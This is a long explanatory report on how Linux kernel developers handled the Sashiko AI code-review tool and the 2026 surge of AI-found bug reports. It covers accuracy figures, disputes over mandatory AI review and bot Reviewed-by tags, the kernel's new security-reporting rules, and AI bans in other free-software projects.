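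Sashiko's developers recommend that contributors run version 0.2.5 on their own computers before posting a patch. A single command reviews the latest commit without sending any email, so contributors can deal with real bugs and false positives in private. The code still goes to the LLM provider unless the contributor has their own model, which matters to companies with unreleased hardware. This version can also take changes from the code-hosting websites GitHub and GitLab, but Sashiko's developers call that feature experimental and do not support it.

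The documentation for 0.2.5 still gives the accuracy figures from version 0.1.6, so they do not measure how much the two extra stages helped.

### The 53 percent measurement

Gushchin's main evidence for Sashiko was a test on 1,000 recent bugs. He identified them through the Fixes tags on later bug fixes and did not filter out the difficult ones. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53 percent of them, or about 530. (The documentation gives 53.6 percent.)

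The repository includes a tool for running tests like this. It has Sashiko review the patches, and an LLM then judges whether the findings match the description of each known bug, marking the bug as detected, partially detected or missed. Gushchin did not say in his announcement whether the 53 percent included partial detections.

He pointed out that human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs, but this follows from how he chose them. Suppose reviewers catch 4,000 bugs on the mailing lists and miss another 1,000. Developers correct the 4,000 before their patches go into the kernel, so those bugs never receive a Fixes tag. A sample built from Fixes tags can contain only the 1,000 that reviewers missed, so the reviewers would score zero on it whether they had caught 4,000 other bugs or only 40.

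The documentation describes Sashiko as "in some sense" already above the human level, but the test cannot show that. A fair comparison would need bugs selected without regard to whether reviewers noticed them. Sashiko might miss many of the 4,000 bugs that people caught. Some of the 1,000 may also have had very little human review, because the kernel is short of reviewers.

The test shows that Sashiko can add to the existing process, because it found about half of a large set of bugs that had got through. With a sample of 1,000 bugs, the margin of error is only about three percentage points either way. Tuning is a more serious concern. Gushchin wrote that the score had risen from the low 30s in a couple of months, thanks to better models and improvements to the prompts and review stages. If the team used the same bugs throughout, the prompts may suit those bugs better than new ones. On the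 other hand, 100 percent was never possible, since reading the code hardly ever reveals some build failures and performance problems.

The 53 percent figure also doesn't measure false positives, since a tool that flagged every line of every patch would have found all 1,000 bugs.

### Estimates of false positives

Gushchin had no comparable test for false positives. He wrote in the announcement that people had checked some of the reviews by hand and found them "rarely dead wrong", though Sashiko sometimes flagged trivial things or raised too many low-value issues. The documentation puts the rate "well within 20% range", based on "limited manual reviews", and adds that most of these cases were in a gray zone. It does not say how many reviews were checked or by whom, so the 20 percent is an informal estimate by the people who built the system.

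Measuring the rate properly is hard. Gushchin wanted a set of commits that experts had certified as perfect, so that any complaint about them would be false. Stoakes doubted that the kernel contained any perfect commits, and Gushchin agreed. A complaint about supposedly good code may identify a real bug that nobody has noticed.

Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko's reviews a required step in memory management, reported a less flattering figure from there. About 60 percent of the reviews identified an actual bug, according to *What’s Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux. Stoakes objected that Morton was counting reviews and not individual comments. If 100 reviews had two comments each, and 60 of the reviews identified at least one real bug, between 60 and 120 of the 200 comments could be correct. The other 40 to 70 percent would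 be wrong or of little use.

That is well above Gushchin's 20 percent, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Gushchin might not have counted a correct remark about a misleading code comment as a false positive, even though it doesn't identify a bug. By May, Christopherson considered the ratio of useful findings to noise "pretty solid", but he again gave no count.

The Microsoft employee analyzed the relevance of 466 findings from Sashiko's reviews of memory-management patches, sorting them with a script that looked for phrases such as "not introduced by this patch". About 72 percent of the findings concerned the submitted change, 12 percent its interaction with existing code, and 9 percent older bugs nearby. The script could not classify the rest. The older bugs were concentrated in 19 percent of the reviews, where they took up 28 percent of the text on average. These findings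 may well be correct, but they leave the patch's submitter to deal with somebody else's bug.

Zhou and colleagues tested Sashiko on a different kind of problem, design choices where several solutions work but one suits the kernel better. In one example, a patch could clear a large block of memory all at once, which is faster, or in steps that let other tasks run in between. They collected 79 such choices from 72 sets of memory-management patches. In every case, human reviewers had discussed the choice and the author had changed the patch. For the test, the researchers told Sashiko to look for design trade-offs, and three LLMs graded its findings, giving half marks for a partial match.

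With GPT-5.6 Luna, Sashiko's recall (the share of the 79 choices it identified) was 0.363. Its precision (the share of its findings that matched one of the choices) was 0.151. Recall varied widely between models, from 0.228 with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.509 with DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. Precision never rose above 0.170.

This does not mean that 85 percent of Sashiko's comments were false positives. A correct report of a memory leak would have scored nothing, because it was not one of the listed choices. The choice of cases also favoured people, since human reviewers had found all 79 problems, whereas Gushchin's test favoured Sashiko because human reviewers had found none of its 1,000 bugs. But the low recall is a reason to doubt that Sashiko can replace a maintainer's judgement about design, even where it catches bugs that the maintainer would miss.

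## Kernel developers' complaints about AI reviews, March to June 2026

Developers began arguing about Sashiko's reviews within days of its launch. Most of those who complained also found the system useful. They objected to the time it took to sort out its mistakes, and to other people deciding that they had to do it.

### The first replies

SeongJae Park was probably the most enthusiastic. He maintains DAMON, a part of the kernel that monitors how programs use memory. Park wrote on March 18 that the launch felt like "the chat-gpt moment". He did not feel ready to run AI tools himself, and with a free public service he didn't have to. He was already forwarding the reviews to his mailing list by hand and wanted Sashiko to email one for every patch. But he had noticed technical errors in some reviews and asked where to report them.

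Stoakes replied the same day. He thanked Gushchin and said the tool was "definitely very useful", but thought it was too early to email its reviews to memory-management developers because the false positives would distract them. In a second message, he guessed that about half the comments on one of his patch series had been useful and the rest noise. The useful comments had led him to fix a number of bugs. He was willing to tell Gushchin which comments were wrong if it took very little effort, and suggested adding a way to do this on Sashiko's website.

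Gushchin worried that this would turn into building another Jira (a large commercial issue tracker). He planned to have Sashiko analyse people's email replies instead. For memory management patches, he proposed initially sending reviews only to the author and a list of volunteers.

In March, Stoakes argued with Andrew Morton, who runs the memory-management tree, about whether authors had to respond to every issue Sashiko reported. But he never turned against AI review. On April 7 he wrote that LLMs were very good at this kind of work and that he was "very much excited" about it, though he expected problems along the way.

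### Morton's condition for merging patches

The argument began in the thread for nine patches that Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory* posted on March 19 to clean up an overcomplicated function. Morton complained that he kept merging patches and then, half a day later, finding questions about them in Sashiko's AI review. He considered waiting 24 hours before merging so that the author could read the review first.

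Two days later Morton went further, writing that he would not take a patch series that Sashiko had failed to apply. Sashiko cannot apply a patch, and so cannot review it, if the author started from a different version of the kernel. Morton would wait to take any other series until the author had either dealt with every question from Sashiko or shown convincingly that Sashiko was wrong.

Stoakes answered, "Andrew, for crying out loud. Please don't do this." He had just spent a 13-hour day revising three patch series, two of which applied to Morton's own tree but not in Sashiko. He called the workload "already insane" and did not see how an author could meet an experimental website's criteria when nobody knew them.

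Pedro Falcato, a developer at SUSE, found the condition "almost insulting" because Morton did not require a review from the human maintainers of the code. Morton replied that very little unreviewed code got through. He said that his first rule was not to add bugs, and that a tool that was right half the time was worth the effort of checking its output. He thought that merging less code as a result would be worthwhile if the code had fewer bugs.

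Others in the thread then counted the reviews. Mike Rapoport found that 115 of 289 memory-management patches in Linux 6.15 (40 percent) had no recorded review. The share had fallen to 13 percent by 6.19, which he attributed to the appointment of sub-maintainers for different parts of the code. Both percentages exclude DAMON. Stoakes used a stricter test, counting patches that no sub-maintainer had written or approved. He found 229 among 1,358 patches since 6.15 (17 percent), but only 7 percent in the unfinished 7.0. Morton's "very very low" was an exaggeration, though both shares were falling.

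The same data show how few people were doing the reviewing. Of the 2,284 reviewed patches that Morton had committed since 6.15, David Hildenbrand had approved 21 percent and Stoakes 16 percent. Stoakes added that he had cut back sharply for a couple of months, partly because of burnout. Rapoport also said that if AI review justified slower merging, so did human review, and that LLMs could not tell whether code would be hard to maintain.

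Before these counts appeared, Morton had posted figures on Sashiko's reviews that were probably the source of the 60 percent hit rate people later quoted. He had searched for his own emails mentioning Sashiko and found 22 that authors had answered by saying their patches needed changes, and two that they had answered by saying no changes were needed. One answer was unclear, and 10 to 15 emails had no answer yet. A few other authors had said that different code needed fixing. Stoakes included ten unanswered emails in the total and calculated that 22 of 35 reviews, or 63 percent, had at least one correct comment. Morton may have been more likely to email an author when a review looked worth forwarding, in which case his sample would overstate Sashiko's accuracy.

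Stoakes and Morton did not disagree much about accuracy. Stoakes thought that about half of the individual comments had some validity, and Morton was willing to assume a 50 percent hit rate for the sake of argument. They disagreed about how much work the other half created. One wrong comment for every real bug is a good ratio if an author can dismiss the wrong comment in a minute. But Stoakes said that many reports were so complicated that only an expert could tell whether they mattered, so the work fell on the same few reviewers.

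He listed other ways the condition could create work. A newcomer might repeatedly revise a patch to fix imaginary problems until a reviewer told them to stop. Sashiko's review might contradict a human maintainer's. And since an LLM often produces new comments when it reviews the same patch again, a series might never be finished. He proposed leaving the decision to the sub-maintainers, who would follow up only critical or high-severity reports that they could confirm without much effort.

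Gushchin, a memory-management maintainer, took a position between the two. He thought it was unreasonable to make people address every issue an LLM raised, because its output varied from run to run, but reasonable to make them address the serious ones. He asked Stoakes to imagine a system that found every bug with a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Stoakes replied that Sashiko was very far from that, and that the process had to suit the tool as it was.

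*What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, which analyzed memory-management reviews, offers some evidence on the noise. Across 16 subsystems, it found only one pair of findings similar enough to count as a repeat, and that pair came from one person submitting similar patches. Its author had suspected that Sashiko kept reporting the same old bugs. The longest findings, averaging 103 words, were about how new code interacted with existing code. These are probably the hardest for a person to come up with and among the slowest to check, so Morton and Stoakes could both have used them as examples.

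In *Neat*, a comment on LWN, calvinowens (2026) described a first review that correctly identified a bug but suggested confusing fixes. The commenter found that rejecting false positives was often a good way to learn, but understood why somebody in a hurry would disagree.

Morton's condition did not become a general rule. On May 28 the developer Yury Norov asked whether Sashiko was now mandatory, because it had been unable to apply one of his patch series. Morton replied that he knew of no team that required it, "but boy it's helpful". However, he had just advised Norov to rework the series on top of a kernel version that Sashiko used, so patch authors could feel some pressure to accommodate the tool even without a rule.

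### A bot's Reviewed-by line

As an April Fools' joke, Park (2026), in *[PATCH] MAINTAINERS*, proposed listing Sashiko as DAMON's first official reviewer. Six weeks later, the bot began approving patches by replying with a Reviewed-by line when it found nothing wrong.

Krzysztof Kozlowski works on devicetree, the kernel's format for describing hardware. In *Stop false review statements* (Kozlowski, 2026), sent on May 16, he argued that a bot could not make the "Reviewer's statement of oversight" that a review tag stands for, and threatened to send a formal objection to every such tag. He also said that Sashiko produced so much "useless noise" that he had changed his mind about its value.

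Guenter Roeck, who maintains the hardware monitoring subsystem, had agreed to the tags there. He asked where the rules prohibited them, since the kernel's AI policy covered contributions and not reviews. Kozlowski quoted the documentation, in which a reviewer speaks as "I" and offers "a statement of opinion", and concluded that only a person could do this. Roeck called that an interpretation and said he would ignore the objections until there was an official policy.

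Jonathan Corbet, who had written the text, gave each of them some support. He said the wording did not settle the matter because no one had really been thinking about automated reviewers at the time. But he and the people who agreed to it had been thinking of humans, and extending it to bots seemed "a stretch" to him.

The practical arguments against the tag were stronger than the grammatical one. Konstantin Ryabitsev explained that adding your name to a commit means taking responsibility for it, and that many tools automatically copy the people named in a commit on later messages about the code. Messages sent to a bot's address might reach nobody. Jani Nikula of Intel said that parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in a change, and use Reviewed-by as one way to record this. A bot's tag could make it look as if a second person had read the patch.

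Nikula also distinguished complaints from approvals. A maintainer can check a reported bug against the code, but a bare approval doesn't show how thorough the review was, and Sashiko's thoroughness depends on the model and the amount of computing used. Sashiko missed almost half of the bugs in Gushchin's own test, so a lack of complaints from it is weak evidence that a patch is sound. Kozlowski pointed to a one-line patch that had received the bot's tag but still did not satisfy its maintainer.

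Gushchin explained that he had only wanted to save maintainers from checking the website to see whether a review had finished without findings. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who leads work on the stable kernels, suggested using an ordinary sentence with a link, which the project's tools would not parse as a tag. Gushchin agreed less than eight hours after Kozlowski's first email.

People kept proposing replacement tags such as "AI-analysed-by" and "Scanned-by". Kozlowski saw no reason to record in the permanent history that a tool had run, since the project doesn't record this for its older checkers. Ts'o would have been content with a link to the discussion.

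### Opposite estimates of the same tool

The dispute over Sashiko's accuracy was harder to resolve. Kozlowski estimated that roughly 80 to 90 percent of its findings were false positives. Roeck replied that roughly 80 to 90 percent of the findings were true in the reviews he had seen. After several weeks, he trusted Sashiko's reviews significantly more than human reviews, and they had found real bugs in patches that already had a Reviewed-by tag.

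Neither man gave a count, and Kozlowski had by then stopped reading the emails. Both may still have described their own experience fairly, since they look after different code and "completely useless", Kozlowski's description of the false positives, could include comments that are correct but trivial. In the same thread, Danilo Krummrich, who works on the kernel's driver core and on Rust code, said Sashiko was decent on C but less reliable on Rust, where it sometimes lost track of how the Rust code related to the C code underneath. A single false-positive rate for the whole kernel would therefore be of little use to a maintainer trying to predict the rate in one subsystem.

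Two media maintainers also took different sides, two months before their subsystem's own dispute. Laurent Pinchart compared the bot with inexperienced human reviewers, whose early reviews can also be noise. He argued that people improve with feedback and become skilled reviewers for the kernel, whereas an LLM does not learn from the conversation. He accepted that maintainers could use LLM reviews if they wanted, but he regarded using such tools as a personal ethical decision and was "strongly against forcing patch authors to act on automated LLM review."

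Mauro Carvalho Chehab wanted authors to take reports from any bot into account, whatever the technology and whoever paid for it. He argued that even a tool with 20 to 30 percent of a reviewer's accuracy would be worth having if it was good at catching security holes that attackers might otherwise find with their own LLMs. He was less happy with the form of the reviews, and would have preferred one short email listing the serious problems. He had received nine separate replies to a series of 13 patches, and some of the replies explained his own changes back to him.

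Chehab's argument depends on Sashiko being much better at security bugs than at other kinds, which nobody in the thread tested. Pinchart's point about learning is right about a single exchange, but Gushchin's team could adjust the prompts in response to complaints, as Mason had done for BPF. Still, a junior reviewer who improves helps the project in more ways than a better prompt does, because that person may eventually become a maintainer.

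### Intel's test bot, Coverity and the closed model

Kozlowski had also called Sashiko "completely closed-source". Gushchin protested that only the model behind the public service was proprietary. Kozlowski answered that the model performed the review.

Chehab wanted an open model that he could run on his own graphics card before posting a patch, even if it was not as good. Willy Tarreau, another kernel developer, was already finding plenty of bugs with one, Qwen3.6. But he was not running Sashiko's whole procedure, which is much more demanding. Gushchin said that an average review used 3.5 million tokens with Gemini. He had tried several open models on his laptop and recalled that the fastest ran at around a hundred tokens per second. At that rate, 3.5 million tokens would take almost ten hours.

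Kroah-Hartman advised taking the free credits from Google while they lasted. Ts'o cited the precedent of Intel's "zero-day bot", which for years had tested kernel patches on expensive hardware and emailed its reports to the public list. The bot was closed source, and some people grumbled about it in the bar at conferences, but no one really complained because the reports were useful and had few false positives. Ts'o thought developers should treat Sashiko the same way. A later email quotes him as having already argued in April that they could "safely ignore" copyright when an LLM only reviewed code.

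Pinchart replied that Intel's bot was a closed front end that ran open tools, such as compilers and static analysers (programs that look for faults in code without running it), while Sashiko is the opposite, an open front end to a closed analysis tool. He thought Coverity, a proprietary static analyser, might be a better comparison.

Pinchart's distinction matters most if the sponsor leaves. A developer who received a compiler error from Intel's bot could run the same compiler without Intel and get the same error. If Google withdrew Gemini, the developers would keep Sashiko's code and prompts but lose the model that reviewed the patches. They could substitute another model, which makes Sashiko more open than Coverity, but the results would be different. Results also differ between runs of the same model, as Gushchin acknowledged.

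Ts'o was right about how kernel developers have treated such tools in practice. He had named Coverity in the same email, so Pinchart's alternative supports the precedent. Chehab counted 4,267 mentions of Coverity in the kernel's history and 138 of Sashiko. Anyone with the knowledge can also check a closed tool's report, because the code it describes is open.

False positives weaken the comparison with Intel's bot, because a failed build is rarely a matter of opinion. Chehab put Sashiko in the same category as older bots, except those that report actual build failures. Ts'o's precedent applied to reports with little noise. Developers in his own subsystem, the ext4 filesystem, had concluded that Sashiko met that standard, but Kozlowski had concluded that it did not.

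### Who should get the email

Ts'o initially had Sashiko's reviews of ext4 patches sent only to the patch's author and himself. The core ext4 developers then discussed the reviews in their weekly video call. They had reservations because Sashiko reported old bugs unrelated to the patch, raised problems they did not care about, and was better at finding faults than at suggesting fixes. But it also found problems that people who knew the code very well had missed, so the developers decided to copy the reviews to the whole ext4 list.

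Gushchin left such choices to each subsystem's maintainers. Kozlowski objected that a subsystem is in practice a mailing list, so one maintainer's choice filled the mailboxes of everyone who followed it. He wanted reviews to go only to the maintainer, or to the maintainer and the author, unless others had asked for them. A colleague then turned out to have put Kozlowski's address on the recipient list for devicetree reviews, and Gushchin removed the address.

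Roeck, by contrast, wanted every review for his subsystems sent to the author and the list. In what he called "a perfect lose-lose situation", people copied on the original patches had complained about not receiving Sashiko's replies, while Kozlowski was complaining about receiving them.

Sending reviews only to the patch's author would reduce email, but Krummrich worried that authors might rewrite patches to satisfy the bot before human reviewers had seen its comments. The reviewers might not want those changes. He asked that the emails include an instruction to raise the bot's points on the mailing list before acting on them. Gushchin also preferred to have someone else look at the comments and suggested copying the list on the reviews. Krummrich doubted that this would be enough, because many people read only the messages addressed to them.

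When an author posted a patch to the lists of several subsystems, Sashiko combined the lists' policies, so people could receive reviews that their own subsystem had not requested. Ts'o suggested sending the review only to the author, the list that had requested it, and that list's maintainer. Gushchin hoped to identify the main list automatically, but said this would not always be possible.

Going into June, each subsystem in practice decided for itself how to handle AI reviews. Kroah-Hartman defended this arrangement by saying that no one was forcing maintainers to use Sashiko. That did not address Pinchart's objection, which he had made on behalf of authors. Under nearly every proposed policy, the author received the review, and no policy let the author decline it.

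## The surge of AI-found bugs in May 2026

While kernel developers were arguing in May about who should receive Sashiko's reviews, AI-assisted searches for old bugs were causing more trouble. By then most of the reports that people sent to the project's private security list were correct, but there were too many of them. This is probably a large part of why Torvalds called AI "a somewhat painful tool" in his July email, where he also insisted that it was useful.

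### From slop to real bugs

Willy Tarreau, who leads development of the web-traffic software HAProxy, helps handle reports sent to the Linux kernel's security list. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. This rose to about ten a week over the following year, and the whole increase was AI slop. Since the start of 2026, the list had been getting five to ten reports a day, or 35 to 70 a week. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to help.

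Greg Kroah-Hartman noticed the same change. In *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), he said that until recently the AI reports had been so obviously wrong that the kernel's developers found them funny. "Something happened a month ago, and the world switched," he said around March 26. He didn't know why. Perhaps many tools had improved, or more people had started looking.

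He repeated the point that day in a social media thread, where people from other projects agreed with him. Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, said that his project was also getting lots of accurate AI reports. His team had earlier stopped paying rewards for bug reports because of AI slop, so he had little reason to overstate the tools' quality. A developer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, had seen the quality of reports rise sharply late in 2025. This was a few months before the change Kroah-Hartman described, so the improvement may have been gradual.

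Kroah-Hartman had tried the tools himself. He gave an LLM what he called "a really stupid prompt", and it returned 60 problems with a fix for each. About two-thirds of the fixes were right. The rest were wrong, but he thought they still pointed to "a relatively real problem". Even the correct patches needed tidying and better descriptions.

This was a single run that Kroah-Hartman graded himself, and he did not say which model he had used. But he is well qualified to judge a kernel patch, and his result fits what Tarreau was seeing on the list. He sounded more critical in August, when he wrote that LLMs were very good at finding suspected security issues but that at least a third of their results were "flat out wrong or harmful". In March, a wrong fix had still led him to a real bug. He may have been describing different material in August, because he made that remark alongside a rule about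 patches from newcomers.

### Duplicate reports and Linux 7.1-rc4

On May 17, Torvalds (2026) complained about the security list in *Linux 7.1-rc4*, his weekly announcement of a test kernel. He objected mainly to the "enormous duplication". People on the list were spending all their time forwarding reports to the right developers, or replying that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month before. Tarreau had written in the spring that duplicates were arriving daily, which had never happened before.

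Duplicate reports arise because the kernel's source code is public and many researchers use the same few models. If two researchers ask the same model to look for memory errors in a network driver, the two lists will differ, but a bug it finds in one run has a good chance of turning up in the other. Each researcher thinks the bug is new and possibly dangerous, and reports it in a private email that the other cannot see. A developer then has to read both reports, work out that they describe the same bug, and answer two people. A third researcher who scans last month's release may report the bug again after it has been fixed.

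Torvalds's solution was to stop treating these bugs as secrets. He wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" and that handling them on a private list made the duplication worse. A private list is meant to give developers time to fix a hole before attackers learn about it. If several researchers can find the hole on the same day, an attacker with the same tools can probably find it too, so secrecy gives developers less time than it used to.

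The argument is strongest for bugs that a common model finds with a simple prompt, and weaker for those found with an unreleased model or after weeks of expert work with an ordinary one. The project still chose a simple rule: anyone who uses AI to find a bug must treat it as public. Tarreau sets out this rule in *Security bugs*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, while accepting that a reporter may have valid reasons to think a bug is still secret.

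### The new rules for reporters

Torvalds was pointing to documentation that he had merged on May 15, according to Larabel's *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug* (2026). Tarreau had written the documentation as three patches.

The first patch reduced the number of emails to the security team. Tarreau (2026) explained in *Documentation* that most maintainers handled reports well without the team's help. Reporters still write to the maintainers of the affected code, but they have to copy the security team only when there are two or fewer recipients or they are new to the process.

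The second defined a security bug more narrowly. The security list is for urgent, easily exploited bugs that give attackers an ability they shouldn't have on a properly configured system. A new document on the kernel's threat model (what it does and does not try to protect against) lists many problems that developers will handle as ordinary bugs, including anything that requires already having administrator rights, most crashes from mounting a deliberately corrupted disk image, and attacks that use a fake USB device. LLMs often misclassify such bugs as security bugs. The systemd developer also complained that the tools reported real bugs as security holes because they did not understand the security model.

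The third patch dealt with AI-assisted reports. Tarreau set out five requirements:

- The report is short and starts with a clear summary, so that nobody has to search several pages for the affected files and versions.
- It is in plain text, because Markdown formatting does not survive forwarding and quoting.
- It describes the impact in facts that someone can check, such as "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN" (the right to change network settings), and leaves out theoretical consequences.
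- The reporter has a reproducer, meaning a program or set of steps that triggers the bug, and has tested it thoroughly.
- The reporter proposes a fix, tests it, and includes a Fixes tag.

Maintainers may ignore reports that don't meet these requirements. Tarreau also asked reporters to use common sense about obscure code. If one person maintains a driver and nobody has touched it for more than a year, it probably has almost no users, and a bug in it may not be worth a maintainer's time.

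Reporters must not post the reproducer. They mention that they have one, and maintainers can ask for it privately. Publishing a working trigger would help attackers, but the rule is a compromise because the public description of the bug helps them too. Tarreau notes that AI tools can often write reproducers, so an attacker may be able to make one from the description. Withholding the reproducer probably gives developers some time, but perhaps not much.

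A later version of the Linux kernel documentation adds instructions for AI assistants. The assistant should read the reporting rules and the threat model, work on an up-to-date copy of the mainline, verify that the bug is real, and write a fix that compiles without warnings. It must then prepare a plain-text report that begins with the recipients' addresses. Levin had also relied on AI assistants to follow written instructions with the coding-assistants document.

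### Torvalds on stage, May 20

Three days after the rc4 announcement, Torvalds answered Dirk Hohndel's questions at the Open Source Summit in Minneapolis. He said the kernel's process had run smoothly for about 20 years and then, "about half a year ago, things changed". Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development*, written for LWN, that the last two releases had each contained about 20 percent more commits than had been usual for many years.

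Torvalds at first suspected that companies were rushing to get code into 7.0 because of the round number, as they had with 6.0. That would not explain why the extra patches continued into 7.1. By early May, when he released 7.1-rc2, he had already written that the patches were "probably due to AI tooling", according to LWN's *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2* (2026).

A 20 percent increase is far below the tenfold productivity gain he had suggested in Tokyo five months earlier. The comparison is rough, because a commit count treats a one-line cleanup the same as a major new feature. AI makes such cleanups especially easy to produce, so the gain in useful code may have been below 20 percent. But commit counts also leave out any time that AI saved reviewers.

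Torvalds was fairly positive about AI. *Open source makes bugs shallow Linus Torvalds says AI makes them public* (2026) quotes him as saying "The conflict is not that AI is bad," though he expected it to require major changes in how people develop software. He was less happy with some of the people using it to look for security holes. He said their first reaction to finding a bug with AI was often to send it to the security list in case it had security implications. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs* reports that the project had learned to give low priority to "drive-by" reports, whose senders would not even answer questions.

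In the rc4 announcement, Torvalds had told researchers to read the documentation, write a patch as well, and "add some real value on top of what the AI did". Kroah-Hartman was already working this way. He had found real bugs in the kernel's code for sharing files with Windows computers by using an AI-assisted fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program unexpected input to make it fail. *While Torvalds Makes Peace With AI in Linux* (Rudra, 2026) reports that by August other contributors were sending in patches tagged the same way as his.

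### Linux 7.1-rc5 and the trivial fixes

Sending a patch with every bug report would not solve everything, because too many minor fixes were also a problem. On May 24, Torvalds released 7.1-rc5 and complained that it was "quite a bit bigger" than an rc5 should be. In the announcement, which the kernel developer Thorsten Leemhuis reposted, Torvalds attributed most of the extra size to trivial fixes for assorted drivers. Several of the patch series had come from AI code review. Torvalds warned that he would start refusing pull requests full of fixes that were not important enough.

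He did not object to the fixes themselves, but he wanted developers to put them in linux-next, the preview tree, and send them during the next merge window. By rc5 the project is supposed to be looking for regressions, which are things that worked in an earlier kernel but no longer do. A bug that has gone unnoticed in a driver for ten years can usually wait a few more weeks.

Merging it early is risky, because any change can break something. Torvalds wrote that a "low chance" is "still not 'zero chance'". If one trivial fix in 200 causes a new problem, the risk from a single fix is only half a percent, but the chance that at least one of 200 such fixes breaks something is about 63 percent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). A mistake that enters during the merge window gets about two months of testing before the release, while one that enters at rc5 may get only two to four weeks. Developers also already knew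 about the old bug, while the new one could affect people whose computers worked well before.

Late fixes can also spread to the stable kernels. Vlastimil Babka, replying to Leemhuis, praised Torvalds's "wise words" but predicted that the stable maintainers would not heed them. Another developer complained that AUTOSEL, the tool that picks patches for the stable kernels, had selected some that were not fixes. Leemhuis partly defended the tool because it also finds real fixes. He wondered whether a tag for regression fixes would help the stable team identify urgent changes. Babka noted that the team had paused its practice of applying every patch AUTOSEL flagged after a complaint from Jens Axboe.

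### The cost of checking

The complaints about rc4 and rc5 had the same cause. AI had made it easy to find possible problems, but maintainers still had to confirm each one, judge whether it mattered, and decide what to do about it. Kroah-Hartman got 60 findings from one careless prompt. If each took half an hour to check, that prompt would create 30 hours of work.

LLMs can write many of the fixes, and Tarreau thinks that many tools are better at writing code than at evaluating it. But somebody still has to test the fixes, and testing a driver fix may require a device that the reporter doesn't own. Under his August rule for drivers/staging, where newcomers learn to submit patches, Kroah-Hartman would reject LLM-generated patches unless they fixed a real security bug and the submitter had tested them on the actual hardware.

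The May documentation moves much of the checking to the reporter, and there is some reason to think this helps. Tarreau wrote that reports were typically good enough when the sender had verified both the bug and the fix. In July, Pinchart defended a similar principle for AI reviews. The two situations are not quite the same, because the author of a new patch expects criticism and is still working on the code, while a bug report may reach a maintainer who last thought about the code years ago.

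Nobody knew how long the surge would last. Tarreau suspected that people were reporting bugs faster than developers were writing them, which would mean the backlog of old bugs would eventually shrink. In an LWN reply titled *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) added that shrinking the backlog depended on checking new code equally hard before merging it, and gave Morton's attempt to require Sashiko as an example. LWN's *Significant raise of kernel security vulnerability reports* quotes Tarreau as expecting much better software in the end, but only after "a huge mess that might last for a few years".

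The reports were still arriving in November, when Kroah-Hartman asked Torvalds to delete vme_user, a driver with no remaining users, because LLMs kept finding "security bugs" in it. According to OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026), he wanted to remove it "to keep from wasting everyone's time".

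## Free-software projects that restrict AI, and the Conservancy's June 2026 recommendations

The "anti-AI projects" Torvalds mentioned do exist. As of November 11, 2026, the online catalogue Open Source Says No listed 22 free-software projects that banned AI-generated contributions. But such bans do not always come from opposition to AI. One of the 22, a list of add-ons for Anthropic's Claude, stopped taking AI-assisted submissions because there were too many. Another, the search engine Meilisearch, advertises AI-powered search and applies its ban only to outside contributors.

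Most of these rules cover code and text that people submit, whereas the July dispute was about AI-generated comments on other people's code.

### Bans based on copyright

The council of Gentoo, a Linux distribution, voted unanimously on April 14, 2024 to forbid any content created with the help of AI language tools, as Górny (2024) announced in *AI policy approved*. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Michał Górny supported the ban because he was worried about copyright, did not trust every contributor to spot "plausible-looking nonsense", and objected to the energy use, job losses and spam that he blamed on AI. The council can reconsider if someone finds a tool that raises no copyright, quality or ethical concerns, so a more accurate model alone would not be enough. In February 2026, a participant in a Debian debate about AI-assisted contributions still cited Gentoo's ban as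 an example.

NetBSD, another operating system, added its rule on May 15, 2024. Under the policy in NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024), LLM-generated code is presumed to be "tainted", a term the guidelines already used for code the committer had not written. Developers need written approval from core, the project's leadership, before committing such code. Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains the worry that a model might reproduce code whose licence conflicts with NetBSD's.

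QEMU, an emulator that lets one computer imitate another, banned LLM output from its patches in June 2025. Its case is the closest to the kernel's, because contributors to both projects sign the Developer's Certificate of Origin. QEMU's *code provenance* rules require contributors to fully understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit. QEMU's developers did not see how anyone could do this for an LLM's output, so they decline any patch that they know or suspect contains it. The kernel's developers accepted such patches under the same certificate. QEMU's reading is more cautious, but the project loses any good patches that an LLM helped to write.

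In May 2026, Paolo Bonzini proposed relaxing QEMU's ban (Bonzini 2026, *docs/devel*). He argued that better tools had made a total ban harder to justify, and that projects accepting AI-assisted code had not yet run into serious legal trouble. He would have allowed AI for tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines, because the project could easily remove these if a copyright problem emerged. Anything larger would have needed a maintainer's agreement beforehand.

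Peter Maydell objected to that exception. He thought that if the aim was to limit how much code QEMU might one day have to remove, the limit should apply to the whole project and not depend on one maintainer's opinion. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise some code as so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. According to the catalogue, QEMU's documentation still contained the total ban on October 12.

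QEMU's developers still use AI despite the ban. Their rules allow it for research, static analysis and debugging, as long as the output stays out of the contribution, so a developer may have an LLM check a patch in private. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that they are also experimenting with LLMs to sort incoming bug reports. They need the help partly because other people use LLMs to produce reports. One reporter filed 120 plausible issues within a few minutes, and another report ran to nearly 4,000 words.

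### Bans meant to protect reviewers

The programming language Zig has one of the strictest rules. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids LLM-generated code and prose, paraphrases of it, and even using an LLM to correct spelling or translate a message. The ban was in place by April 30, 2026, when Willison (2026) wrote about it.

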